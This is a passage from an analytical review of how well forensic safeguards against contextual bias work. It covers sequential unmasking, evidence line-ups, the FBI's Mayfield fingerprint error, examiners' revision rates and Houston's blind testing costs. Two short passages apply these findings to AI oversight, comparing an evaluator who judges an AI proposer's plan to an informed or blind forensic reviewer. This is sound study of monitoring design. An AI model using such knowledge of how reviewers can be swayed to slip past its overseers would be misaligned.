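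### The credibility experiment

*Blind to the Truth?* reports the other preregistered experiment, which used a more subjective task. Its 467 participants read a victim's statement in a sexual abuse case and scored it on four criteria from Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a method of checking statements for features thought to be more common in true accounts than in invented ones. They then judged the statement's overall credibility. They received contextual information before scoring the criteria, after scoring them or not at all.

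The contextual information had no effect on the criterion scores, even when participants saw it first. But it strongly biased their overall judgement of credibility, and sequencing didn't give the protection the researchers had expected.

This result is harder for supporters of sequencing to explain away. Scoring a statement takes more interpretation than counting convictions, so the context had a better chance to distort the initial scores. It didn't, so sequencing had no bias to prevent at that stage. Bias appeared when people combined the scores with everything else they knew to reach a single verdict. They did this last in every condition, when those who had received the context late knew as much as those who had received it early.

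Schiffer's fingermark experiments and the death investigation experiment fit the same pattern. If most bias enters at the last step, a safeguard has to act on that step. *Blind to the Truth?* recommends standardising the whole assessment, and Oberlader and Verschuere similarly suggest rules for when an assessor may depart from a risk scale and by how much. The 2008 DNA protocol already had such a safeguard, because the laboratory fixed its statistics before anyone saw the suspect's profile. An analyst who follows the protocol has much less freedom at the last step than the participants in these experiments had, so their failure to resist bias doesn't show that the protocol would fail.

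### Working examiners and the order of comparison

Sequential unmasking was mainly designed to keep the suspect's sample from influencing how an examiner reads the trace evidence. Neither preregistered experiment tested whether it does this. Two studies with working examiners come closer, but both have large gaps.

Before comparing a fingermark with anything, a fingerprint examiner decides whether it is good enough to use. In a 2013 report for the US Department of Justice, *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim tested whether seeing a comparison print affects this decision. Examiners saw some marks alone and others beside a matching or non-matching print.

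Examiners were more inclined to call a mark suitable when the comparison print next to it did not match, and less inclined when it did. The usual account of circular reasoning predicts the opposite, because a matching print should help an examiner see ridges in the blur. Perhaps obvious differences made a mark look usable for an exclusion, while examiners held a possible match to a higher standard. This bias could do harm, since a laboratory would discard some marks that came from the suspect.

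A colleague's opinion also influenced examiners, who were more likely to call a mark unsuitable if they knew that someone else had done so. Knowing that a colleague had called it suitable made no difference. Both kinds of influence were weaker among examiners with a professional certificate. Marks that examiners had called unsuitable without any biasing context were mostly still called unsuitable when examiners believed that the case was a major one and that a colleague had already identified someone from the mark.

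This study is the best evidence that seeing reference material can change an examiner's first decision about a mark. An examiner who records that decision before seeing the reference print avoids the influence. The study tested only decisions about suitability, so it does not show whether the eventual conclusions would have been more accurate.

*Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures* (Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurately people judged whether signatures were genuine. The participants were 85 document examiners from the United States, Australia and Canada, and 28 laypeople. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The signatures appeared in five formats. In the format the researchers called sequential unmasking, participants saw the disputed signature alone and then beside a growing number of known genuine ones.

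| Format | Examiners' accuracy | Laypeople's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed signature first, then the comparison | 78.6% | 64.4% |
| Known signatures first, then the comparison | 94.8% | 79.8% |
| Signatures one at a time | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Signatures all together | 71.9% | 69.6% |
| Sequential unmasking | 74.8% | 61.0% |

Examiners did best when they saw the known signatures first, which is the order that sequential unmasking forbids. This may not count against the procedure, because the formats used different signatures and those in the known-first format may have been easier. Laypeople also did about 15 points better with them than with the disputed-first ones, and examiners spent about half as long looking at them. Both facts fit that explanation, but neither proves it.

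The comparison between signatures shown one at a time and all together is fairer. *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures*, a conference abstract by the same team (Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues, 2019), reports that the researchers balanced the two formats across the same 16 comparisons. Examiners were right 71.2% of the time with one format and 71.9% with the other. The final report treats this as support for the hypothesis that showing signatures together is more accurate, but with about 680 decisions in each format, a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

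None of the participants received a confession or any other biasing story, so the study can't show whether any format protects against one. It does show that examiners often change their minds even without such a story. In the sequential unmasking format, they first judged the disputed signature on its own. They changed 28% of their decisions when the first known signature appeared and 34% when the second did. The rate fell to 11% with the third and to 3% or less after that.

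Before the examiner had seen any known writing, LSU would ask only for a reading of the disputed signature, not a verdict on who wrote it. If examiners must give a full verdict too early, they will rightly abandon some of those verdicts later. A reviewer who treats every change as a sign of bias will then mostly be flagging examiners who learned something new. The same risk applies when an evaluator must approve or reject an AI system's plan before seeing any reasons for it.

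### Evidence line-ups

Evidence line-ups hide which print is the suspect's, but they don't control when the examiner learns about the case. Experiments suggest that they reduce bias, at least among people without training. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two such experiments. The first replicated a 2018 study in which line-ups had neutralised the effect of contextual information on novices comparing fingerprints. The second used line-ups only at the verification stage, which would cost a laboratory less. In both experiments, line-ups reduced the effect of suggestive information and made false matches to innocent suspects less common. Sequencing still lacks experimental evidence that it reduces bias in the final judgement.

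Line-ups can also reduce correct matches. In another experiment, Rath and colleagues tested 105 forensic science students, about half of whom had some training in fingerprint analysis. Line-ups reduced false matches to innocent suspects from 29.9% to 9.7%, but they also reduced correct matches from 66.5% to 44.9%.

A match to the suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 with the standard method and 4.6 with the line-up. With the line-up, a court would get fewer matches, but each would be stronger evidence. Students who picked a print from a line-up were also overconfident, with their confidence exceeding their accuracy by 28 percentage points on average, whereas students using the standard method were slightly underconfident.

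Experienced examiners reacted differently from the students, many of whom had picked a filler. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (2020), Kukucka, Dror and three colleagues tested 43 examiners. The line-ups again led to fewer correct identifications, but errors were rare. The examiners became more cautious and gave more inconclusive answers. The line-ups occasionally exposed an error that the standard method would have missed.

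An inconclusive answer does less damage than a false match, so this result is better than the one with students. It also makes the advantage of line-ups harder to measure among experts. If examiners rarely make false matches with either method, a study of 43 people is unlikely to show that line-ups prevent them, while the loss of correct identifications is easy to see.

### Limits on revision and other untested parts

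No published experiment seems to have tested the limits on revision that distinguish LSU from the original procedure. In the risk scale experiment, participants could depart from the score by any amount, without asking anyone or rating their confidence beforehand. Dror and colleagues could reasonably say that the experiment confirmed their worry about unrestricted revision.

A test of these limits could easily be misleading. Suppose researchers repeated the risk scale experiment but allowed nobody to depart from the scale. Every final assessment would match the score, so the measured bias would be zero, even if the score was badly wrong and the later information would have corrected it. An experiment on revision limits therefore has to use cases with known answers and count the good corrections that the limits block as well as the biased changes.

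Other parts of the procedure also lack direct tests. In their reply, Oberlader and Verschuere call for experiments on documenting each change, on using LSU-E as a whole, and on benefits other than reduced bias, such as transparency. Transparency matters a great deal if sequencing mainly protects the first record, but it helps only if readers notice the difference between that record and the final judgement and draw the right conclusion from it. The experiments in this section didn't test this, because they studied only the people making the judgements.

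A good experiment on LSU would give working examiners difficult marks with known sources and tell some of them that the suspect had confessed. It would vary when they heard this, when they saw the suspect's print and how freely they could revise. If hearing about the confession early raised the false match rate from 5% to 10%, and hearing about it late removed the whole increase, about 430 comparisons in each condition would usually be enough to detect the benefit. Detecting a benefit half that size would take about 2,000 in each. An experiment of that size is feasible, since the signature study collected more than 4,700 decisions from 85 examiners.

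## Casework records of mistaken and revised conclusions

Laboratory experiments can't fully reproduce the conditions in which examiners make serious mistakes in real cases. The most detailed record of such a mistake concerns the FBI, which in 2004 linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingermark that someone else had left. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General interviewed about 70 people and consulted three outside fingerprint examiners to reconstruct the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The investigators also had the fingerprints of the man who left the mark, so they could check every feature the FBI had relied on.

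### The database search

The Madrid bombs killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found fingermarks on a plastic bag of detonators and sent digital images to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features on one fingermark so that a computer could compare it with the prints of more than 47 million people.

The computer returned lists of up to 20 candidates. Mayfield's print, on file because police had arrested him as a teenager, ranked fourth on one of them. Green decided it matched. He then stopped checking the other candidates on that list, as was the laboratory's usual practice.

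The mark came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints were not in the database. When the right person is missing, a search of this size still finds the people whose prints look most like the mark. Ten features of the mark agreed at least roughly with the fingers of both Daoud and the man wrongly identified, which the investigators considered extremely unusual. A postal inspector who had spent 14 years on a certification board told them that he had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications, and that all but one had started with a computer search. His count suggests where mistakes are likely, but it isn't an error rate because it leaves out all the correct identifications that started the same way.

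### The features that changed

Green charted 15 features that the mark and Mayfield's print supposedly shared. Five did not exist on Daoud's finger. All five were blurred or ambiguous in the mark, and none was among the seven that Green had marked before the search. The investigators concluded that Green had reasoned in a circle. The ten real similarities had persuaded him that the prints matched, and he then began to see details from Mayfield's print in the mark.

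Green also changed five of his original seven features. He moved one by a single ridge, and for the other four he changed his mind about whether a ridge ended or forked, which can be hard to tell in an unclear mark.

| Feature | Green's first reading | His reading after seeing Mayfield's print | Daoud's print |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Fork | Ending | Fork |
| 5 | Fork | Ending | Ending |
| 12 | Fork | Ending | Fork |
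| 13 | Ending | Fork | Ending |

Green's original position for the moved feature was also right, so four of his five changes replaced a correct reading with a wrong one. The change to feature 5 was an improvement, even though he made it to fit the wrong man's finger. He also misread two other features, both forks, as endings before and after seeing Mayfield's print.

Green had therefore done part of what sequential unmasking requires by recording features of the mark before seeing the suspect's print. But he had made this record for the computer, and he told the investigators that he ignored it when he compared prints. No FBI rule prohibited him from changing the record or required him to explain any changes. The record did not prevent the misidentification, but it later helped the investigators work out how it happened.

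A stricter rule on revision might have made Green stop and ask why he was changing most of his first readings, but it might also have produced more excuses. The whole upper left part of the mark failed to match Mayfield's print, and the FBI examiners attributed this to a second touch, perhaps by another finger or another person. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap between the two parts, which suggested a single touch. The examiners had explanations for the other differences too, each plausible on its own, but the investigators complained that there were too many of them.

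One option under LSU lets examiners add features but not delete them. It would not have prevented the problem, because the five imaginary features were all additions. The pores and other tiny details that the FBI examiners cited were also additions, and none of them corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. Green hadn't looked for usable details of that kind until he began the comparison. One pair of dots, which the head of his unit found "very persuasive", appeared in a rolled print of Mayfield's finger but not in a flat print taken on the same day.

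### Verification and the Spanish disagreement

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, verified this one knowing that Green had already declared a match. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, also reviewed the result. He said the upper left part of the mark gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation. He later admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review.

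On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI Laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. It sent Wieners to Madrid to explain its position but did not ask a new examiner to look at the prints. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and he spent two weeks in custody. On 19 May Kenneth Moses, an outside expert appointed by the court, agreed that the mark was Mayfield's. The FBI withdrew the identification on 24 May, after the Spanish police had identified Daoud.

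Several members of an expert panel that the FBI convened soon after the mistake believed that Massey went along with Green because he knew Green's answer, and some called the verification "tainted". The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude this. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning, and colleagues described him as independent-minded.

The investigators also gave weight to Moses reaching the same conclusion without any pressure from FBI colleagues. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Moses knew the FBI's answer too. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake shows that an examiner outside the FBI could get this comparison wrong, but it doesn't show that knowing the FBI's answer was harmless.

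Wieners also told the investigators that he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since taking over the unit in 2001, although it had made thousands of identifications. Such near-total agreement could mean that the first examiners were very careful or that the verifiers were hardly checking.

### What the record supports and what people have added

Mayfield is a Muslim, and people suggested, in his lawsuit and elsewhere, that his religion had influenced the examiners. The investigators rejected this explanation for the original match because Green made it before he had looked up Mayfield's name, and the records he then consulted did not mention religion. By the time of the Spanish report, however, the laboratory knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The Inspector General concluded that these facts had probably contributed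 to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

Contextual information probably didn't cause the mistaken match to Mayfield, though it may have delayed its correction. Hiding the case file from Green would have made little difference to the original match, because he knew almost nothing about Mayfield when he made it. The bias that the investigators could demonstrate came from the reference print, which Green needed for the comparison.

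They found no evidence that the pressure of a terrorism case was a significant cause either. Green had searched at least seven other marks from the same investigation without declaring a match.

The FBI's own accounts are less reliable on some points. Moses, the outside expert, gave his opinion five weeks after the Spanish had reported a negative result, but the FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* mentions his confirmation before the Spanish doubts, so readers could easily assume it came first. *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, a set of slides by FBI examiner Melissa Gische, condenses his role to "Defense expert verified identification". Mayfield's lawyers had chosen Moses, but a reader could easily mistake his verification for a blind check. FBI spokespeople also blamed the quality of the Spanish image at first, but the investigators found that this had not caused the error.

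### The FBI's reforms

By 2011 the FBI had moved to the linear procedure. Its examiners had to finish and document their analysis of a mark before looking at any known print, according to the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

At the same time, the FBI also began requiring examiners to have physical evidence for any explanation of a difference between two prints. It extended training in the comparison method from about four hours to six weeks, and it introduced blind verification for the riskiest cases, such as those that depended on a single mark. In ordinary verifications, the second examiner still received the first one's documentation, although the FBI's procedures called this an "independent" examination.

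The laboratory told the investigators that it had not issued a report with a known fingerprint error since 2004, but that leaves out any errors nobody has discovered. The Mayfield mistake came to light because the Spanish police kept working on the mark and found the man who had left it. In most cases no second police force examines the mark, so a wrong identification could stay on file as correct. Even if errors did become rarer, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from the linear procedure rather than better training or the other reforms.

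Tests with known answers avoid the first of these problems. In an FBI study of examiners' accuracy, other participants who independently made the same comparisons would have caught every false identification and most false exclusions. This is good evidence that blind verification works, at least under test conditions. A laboratory can also slip cases with known answers into its ordinary work, as Houston's does.

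### How often examiners revise their first record

The Mayfield file can't show whether it was unusual for Green to change so many features, because nobody investigates the revisions behind a correct identification. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) provides a baseline. The FBI funded the study and employed two of its four authors.

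The researchers gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each. In 17 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger, and in the other 5 they came from different fingers. The examiners didn't know this split. The software showed only the mark at first, and examiners marked its features and coloured each area according to how clear it was. If they judged the mark usable, the software revealed the known print and logged every change they made after that.

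| Source and conclusion | Comparisons | Examiner added or deleted a feature | Features added, relative to the number first marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same finger, identified | 1,695 | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Same finger, inconclusive | 554 | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Same finger, wrongly excluded | 130 | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Different fingers, wrongly identified | 1 | 100% | 76.5% |
| Different fingers, inconclusive | 150 | 23.3% | 5.1% |
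| Different fingers, excluded | 427 | 28.1% | 4.6% |

Every examiner revised something. Overall, they left 87% of their original features exactly where they were, moved 6% and deleted 7%.

The single false identification looks a lot like the Mayfield case. The examiner had marked 17 features, then deleted 16, moved the other, added 13 new ones, and rated the comparison easy. Ten other examiners received the same pair, and none of them declared a match. When Dror and colleagues proposed LSU, they cited this error as a reason to keep track of changes. They did not mention that nine in ten correct identifications also involved added or deleted features.

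That omission matters, because a laboratory that treated any such change as a warning sign would have flagged about 1,530 correct identifications in this study along with the one false identification. Flagging only comparisons in which the examiner kept none of the original features would produce fewer false alarms, but would not eliminate them. The examiner who made the false identification kept none in 16 of 22 comparisons, and only one of those 16 was a false identification. Ulery and colleagues concluded that extensive changes are not a sensitive or specific sign of a false identification. They thought it more promising to look for examiners whose overall rate of change is abnormally high. This examiner deleted 7.5 features per comparison, against a median of 0.7.

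### When a revision is a correction

Examiners have good reasons to revise their markings. In a blurred area, an examiner may be sure that three ridges become two, but not exactly where. The known print shows where to look, and the examiner moves the mark. Examiners may also add a detail they noticed earlier but didn't bother to mark. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and thought most looked reasonable.

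The inconclusive comparisons support this. Examiners had not declared a match in these comparisons, so they had no identification to justify. Yet they added features almost three times as often when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers (14.4% against 5.1%). The most likely reason is that a matching print draws attention to details that are actually in the mark.

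Some revisions recovered useful evidence. In 103 comparisons, examiners first judged a mark good enough only to exclude people, then correctly identified someone from it after seeing the known print. In another 187 comparisons, examiners gave the mark the same low rating but the known print came from a different person, and they made no false identifications. A rule that held examiners to their first opinion would have prevented 103 correct identifications and no false ones.

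However, a correct conclusion doesn't prove that the examiner reached it properly. The panel found occasional features that nobody could have detected in the mark without seeing the known print. Copying a feature from the known print to the mark does no visible harm when both come from the same finger, because the feature is on that finger, but it is dangerous when the suspect is innocent. Of 140 identifications that rested on eight or fewer matching features, 93 included at least one feature that the examiner had added after seeing the known print.

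The figures also show how restrictive LSU's limits on revision could be. In an average correct identification, the examiner began with about 17 features, added three or four and deleted one. A 10% cap would have allowed only one or two changes. Extra scrutiny for changes to confident judgements would also be a heavy burden. In 72% of identifications, examiners changed features in areas they had marked as clear, which was supposed to mean that they were certain about every feature there.

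These rates may not carry over to casework. The examiners knew they were in a study, and some were unfamiliar with the software. Many also came from laboratories where examiners mark only a few features before starting the comparison, so some of the additions only filled in an incomplete first record. Examiners who knew they would have to justify later changes would presumably take more care over the first version.

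### Blind and informed review of firearms evidence

Massey's verification left almost nothing for investigators to examine, but a laboratory can learn something about deference by comparing many reviews. Mattijssen and colleagues did this in the Dutch field study of bullet and cartridge case comparisons described earlier. The odds of disagreement were five times higher for blind reviewers than for reviewers who knew the first examiner's conclusion.

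An invented example shows what a gap of that size could mean. Suppose two examiners each answer yes or no to the same 100 comparisons, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first examiner makes ten mistakes. The second, reviewing blind, disagrees with nine of them and also wrongly disagrees with nine of the 90 correct answers, for a total of 18 disagreements. If an informed reviewer's odds of disagreeing are a fifth as high, that reviewer disagrees only about four times. Even if all of those disagreements are correct, about six of the ten mistakes go undetected.

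The informed reviewer in this example also raises far fewer false alarms. Whether blind review is better overall depends on what happens after a disagreement. If a third examiner looks carefully at the evidence, resolving the nine false alarms takes some time, and the laboratory may catch nine mistakes. If the laboratory automatically adopts the more cautious answer, it loses some correct conclusions.

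The Dutch examiners worked on real cases, where the true source of a bullet is usually unknown, so the study can measure how often reviewers disagree but not how often they are right. The gap was wider when the first examiner had the higher professional status, which looks like deference. Deferring could be sensible if senior examiners make fewer mistakes, but then the reviewer's agreement shouldn't count as a separate check.

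An evaluator who has seen an AI proposer's plan resembles the informed reviewer, because the plan is the proposer's answer. Withholding the rationale is like giving a second firearms examiner the first one's conclusion without the notes, which the Dutch study did not test. Having the evaluator work out an approach to the task before seeing the plan would be closer to blind review.

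## What the safeguards cost laboratories

In the 2009 exchange, Krane and colleagues claimed that sequential unmasking had "virtually no cost". That is about right for equipment, since an examiner needs nothing new to look at a mark before looking at a suspect's print. But the procedure takes staff time, causes delays, and requires effort to keep one colleague from learning what another knows. Laboratories have described these burdens more often than they have estimated their cost. The most detailed figures come from Houston, but they are for blind testing, a different safeguard with different costs.

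### Staff and time

Thompson thought an analyst could follow the procedure alone with little extra effort, but that relies on the analyst not to look ahead. A laboratory that wants a firmer guarantee has to give the suspect's sample to somebody else.

Slides published by NIST describe case managers, which they call *context managers*, at the Victoria Police forensic department in Australia and at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. One person can hold the role permanently, or colleagues can take turns. The Dutch version deals mainly with case information such as confessions, so it is closer to blinding than to sequencing, but the same person could also hold back the suspect's sample.

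Analysts can take turns as case manager only if a laboratory has enough of them. *DNAmix 2021* (Brinkac, Richetelli and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 86 DNA laboratories, which had from one analyst to more than 50. A lone analyst cannot have a separate case manager. Two analysts can manage each other's cases, but whoever manages a case has read the file and cannot verify the result blind, so blind verification requires a third person.

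Dror also thinks nobody should compare fingerprints they collected at the crime scene themselves, because they would do so knowing everything they saw there. A large city force can easily give the two jobs to different people, but a small one might have to hire a second specialist or send its fingerprints elsewhere.

Sequencing could take a laboratory with ten examiners about 420 hours a year, or a quarter of one full-time job. This is a rough estimate based on mostly invented numbers. It assumes that the examiners make 5,000 comparisons a year between them, and that filing the first record and releasing the suspect's print takes five minutes each time.

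The revision rule could increase this time by almost half. In the FBI-funded study of fingerprint markings, examiners changed features in areas they had marked as clear in 72% of identifications. At that rate, if 1,000 of the 5,000 comparisons end in an identification and a colleague spends 15 minutes on a blind review of each one with such a change, the reviews take another 180 hours. That brings the total to about 600 hours, or 3% of the ten examiners' working time. Most laboratories could spare that time, but one with a long backlog would notice the loss.

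Real laboratories have published little that could replace these guesses. Costa Rica's Department of Forensic Sciences tried linear sequential unmasking (LSU) in its handwriting and disputed documents section and reported on the pilot in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025) describes American support for the pilot, including a study tour of U.S. laboratories, but gives no figures for cost or turnaround time. The pilot introduced bias training and blind proficiency tests along with LSU, so even full accounts might not show how much LSU itself cost.

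The same document notes that very few laboratories have successfully introduced significant measures against bias, which would be surprising if the measures were almost free. Cost may be one reason, but examiners who believe that experience protects them from bias have little reason to adopt even a cheap safeguard. Researchers may also have been asking for things that laboratories can't readily do. Quigley-McBride, lead author of the LSU-Expanded (LSU-E) worksheet, told CSAFE that researchers' suggestions are rarely in a form that a laboratory could implement directly.

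Researchers have given handwriting examiners more practical attention than most forensic specialists. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) summarises an American project that worked on protocols for handwriting examiners and bloodstain analysts, using case managers, sequential unmasking and blind re-examination. Kouwenhoven (2019) interviewed 19 document examiners, some in government laboratories and others in private practice, about what they see as the barriers to managing contextual information. Private practice looks like the harder setting, because examiners who work alone must also take calls from clients who want to explain the case.

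*Contextual information management* describes a forensic agency in New Zealand that wanted a protocol for bloodstain evidence that would disrupt its workflow as little as possible. After consulting managers and staff at length, the agency chose blind verification, in which a reviewer interprets the bloodstains without seeing the case information or the first examiner's notes. This seems to add little work mainly because someone was going to review the interpretation anyway, but it does not protect the first examiner's interpretation from the influence of case information.

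### Houston's blind testing programme

A blind test measures how well a laboratory works by giving an examiner fake evidence disguised as an ordinary case, while someone else in the laboratory knows what the answer should be. It doesn't change the order in which the examiner sees information, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of sequencing.

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in toxicology in September 2015 and had extended it to six disciplines by 2018. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme had submitted 973 samples by the end of 2018, and that analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily. By then the laboratory aimed for blind tests to make up about 5% of its casework.

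| Discipline | Blind tests per month, 2018 | Supplies for blind tests, 2018 | Ordinary proficiency tests, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicology | 14 | $28,901 | $1,765 |
| Seized drugs | 30 | $165 | $3,060 |
| Fingerprints | 13 | $20 | $6,060 |
| DNA and body fluids | 10 | $0 | $8,262 |
| Firearms | 1 | $0 | $2,245 |
| Digital devices | 1 | $378 | $2,490 |
| Audio and video | 1 | $221 | $4,125 |

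Miscellaneous supplies cost another $334, which brings the year's total to about $30,000. Nearly all of it went on toxicology, because the laboratory buys tubes of blood with a known alcohol content. The other disciplines mostly used materials already on hand. Police supplied drugs due for destruction, staff left their own fingerprints on tools and drinks cans, and the firearms managers fired guns from the laboratory's collection. Supplies for blind tests in these disciplines came to about $1,100, while the same disciplines spent about $26,000 on ordinary proficiency tests, in which analysts know they are being tested.

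Labour is the larger expense. Five people in the quality division worked on the programme alongside their other duties, and one did most of the work. Hundl and colleagues conclude that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff, but they don't report staff costs. At $80,000 a year each, two staff would cost more than five times as much as the supplies.

People outside the laboratory can do part of this work. In 2015 and 2016 the Dutch police created 21 cartridge case comparisons and, under the supervision of the University of Twente, submitted them to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as if they were real cases. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues report in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* that the institute's examiners drew 53 conclusions from them. The police and the university presumably did much of the work that Houston's quality division does itself.

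Houston also uses blind verification in its firearms section. After both examiners finish, a manager compares their results. If the results differ, the examiners discuss their reasons and try to agree. If they can't, a third examiner does an independent analysis.

Eight of the first 40 blind verifications (20%) led to such a discussion, and none needed a third examiner. Because the sample is small, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%. At 20%, a laboratory that verified 500 comparisons a year blind would hold about 100 discussions. If each took two examiners an hour, the discussions would take about 200 examiner-hours a year.

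The benefit Houston got from this effort is harder to determine. Nobody can tell how many of the eight differences came to light because of the blinding without knowing how often examiners at the same laboratory disagree in ordinary verifications. The discussions also ended in agreement, but the examiner who gave way may have been right.

A conference abstract published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2018) suggests a cheaper option for DNA laboratories: a strong technical review could limit the effect of bias on the final result. It adds that laboratories should weigh any control against the constraints they work under. That is reasonable, but an ordinary review can be very weak. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* quotes a participant in a commercial firearms test who had declared a false match. A qualified colleague who knew the first conclusion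 had verified it, agreeing "without any further discussion", so the laboratory did not get an independent second opinion.

### Delay

Waiting for information can delay a case without adding to the examiner's work. If a case manager releases suspects' prints once a day, at four o'clock, an examiner who finishes the first record of a mark at ten in the morning waits six hours for the print, but can start on another mark in the meantime. The laboratory completes as many cases as before, though each takes a few hours longer. That hardly matters for a burglary whose trial is months away. In a kidnapping, the manager would have to be available at once, perhaps at night, and the laboratory would have to pay someone to be on call.

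Disaster victim identification shows how an investigation can avoid most of the waiting. Under INTERPOL's procedure, one team examines the bodies while another collects information about the missing people from their families. The results come together only at a later stage, which INTERPOL calls reconciliation. The first team doesn't have to wait for the families' information because it doesn't need it until then.

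*Operation makalu air crash* (Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2023) describes how staff kept the examination of the bodies separate from the family interviews after a cargo plane crash in Nepal killed both crew members in May 2018. The bodies reached Kathmandu at 3.15 in the afternoon. The examinations ran from five until eight, other staff interviewed the families the same day, and the reconciliation was complete by eleven that night. The separation may not have slowed the work, but it did require more people, since the operation used 11 forensic medicine experts for two bodies.

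### Leaks

In Kathmandu the separation failed anyway. Before the dental examination, a member of the team that dealt with the families told the forensic dentist informally that one of the men had lost an upper right back tooth. Colleagues had already tentatively identified one of the bodies from its appearance. The dentist checked that part of its mouth, found the tooth missing, and presumed the identification was settled.

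The department's rules required a full dental examination of every body, which revealed that the other man was also missing an upper back tooth, on the left. A distressed family could easily confuse left and right, so the missing tooth could not tell the two men apart. The team relied instead on physical features and personal belongings, supported by age estimates from the men's teeth.

Dahal and colleagues present this as a near-miss and recommend sequential unmasking to prevent another. Their data suggest the dentist's first guess was probably right. The family that mentioned the tooth had lost a man of 54, the other victim was 30, and the body with the gap on the right was the one with worn teeth and receding gums. But the dentist had checked only one spot in one mouth, which was much weaker evidence than it seemed at the time. The rule requiring a full examination exposed that weakness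 even though the information had already leaked. Sequential unmasking would not have provided that protection once someone had talked.

Houston's experience shows how much effort it takes to hide tests from examiners, whose job is to notice small details. Analysts spotted 51 of 861 completed tests, or about 6%, excluding blind verifications, which the examiners knew about. The clues included handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, blood kits with consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody using it would put their hands. One examiner correctly guessed that a gun came from a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before.

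The quality staff responded by writing more messily, sometimes with their non-dominant hand, and by studying how the police package real evidence. In 2017 the laboratory moved to a new records system that hides the tests from everyone outside the quality division. Several police officers also agreed to let the staff submit requests under the officers' names.

These analysts had a reason to look for tests, because the laboratory gave them a gift card for catching one and fined them a dollar for a false alarm. The 6% therefore does not estimate how often an examiner would work out that a suspect had confessed. Concealing case information would take similar work, though, because a laboratory has to control its software, packaging and chain-of-custody records as well as its conversations.

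Laboratories can stop requesting some potentially biasing information at almost no cost by deleting questions from their evidence submission forms. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?*, found that 16.5% of the forms they studied asked for information with a high potential for bias and no discernible relevance to comparing fingerprints. Detectives could still write the same information under "other remarks" after those questions are deleted.

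### The medical objection

Lockhart and Satya-Murti compared efforts to reduce bias in forensic and clinical work, which brought medicine into the debate about context. Doctors use a patient's history to decide where to look and what to look for. If a radiologist knows that a patient fell on an outstretched hand, a faint line in a wrist bone deserves a second look, but without the history the radiologist may pass over it. On this view, an examiner who works without context will make fewer biased judgements but also miss things.

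The usual reply is that this objection confuses linear sequential unmasking (LSU) with blinding. Dror describes LSU as more about putting information in the best order than about withholding it. Under LSU, a radiologist would look at the image of a patient's wrist first, write down what it showed, and then read about the patient's fall.

Studies of radiologists support the premise of the objection. In 2004 Clement Loy and Les Irwig reviewed research in which doctors read diagnostic tests with and without clinical information. On the whole, the information made the readings somewhat more accurate, mainly because the doctors missed less disease. But expectations can also mislead doctors. Thomas Egglin and Alvan Feinstein reported in 1996 that radiologists were more likely to see blood clots in the same lung images when the rest of the batch included many diseased patients.

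Findings like these show that permanent blinding can do harm, but they don't show that a delay does. A radiologist who reads the history second can go back to the scan with it in mind, and should recover most of what a blind reading would miss. If this second look takes one minute per scan, 1,000 scans need about 17 extra hours. A hospital would have to weigh that time against the value of a first reading made without the history, and many would probably decide that they don't need one. A radiologist's report goes to a doctor treating the patient, so its independence from the rest of the evidence matters less than it would in court.

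A second look is also impossible if the examiner has used up the evidence or treated it incorrectly. ISHI's *Balancing Effort and Ease*, a talk from a DNA practitioner's point of view, warns that knowing nothing about the events of a case can harm both workflow and interpretation, because a laboratory needs some information to choose its methods. The 2008 protocol already addressed part of this problem by letting an informed case manager choose the tests. The objection therefore applies to a laboratory that blinds everyone or saves money by doing without the case manager.

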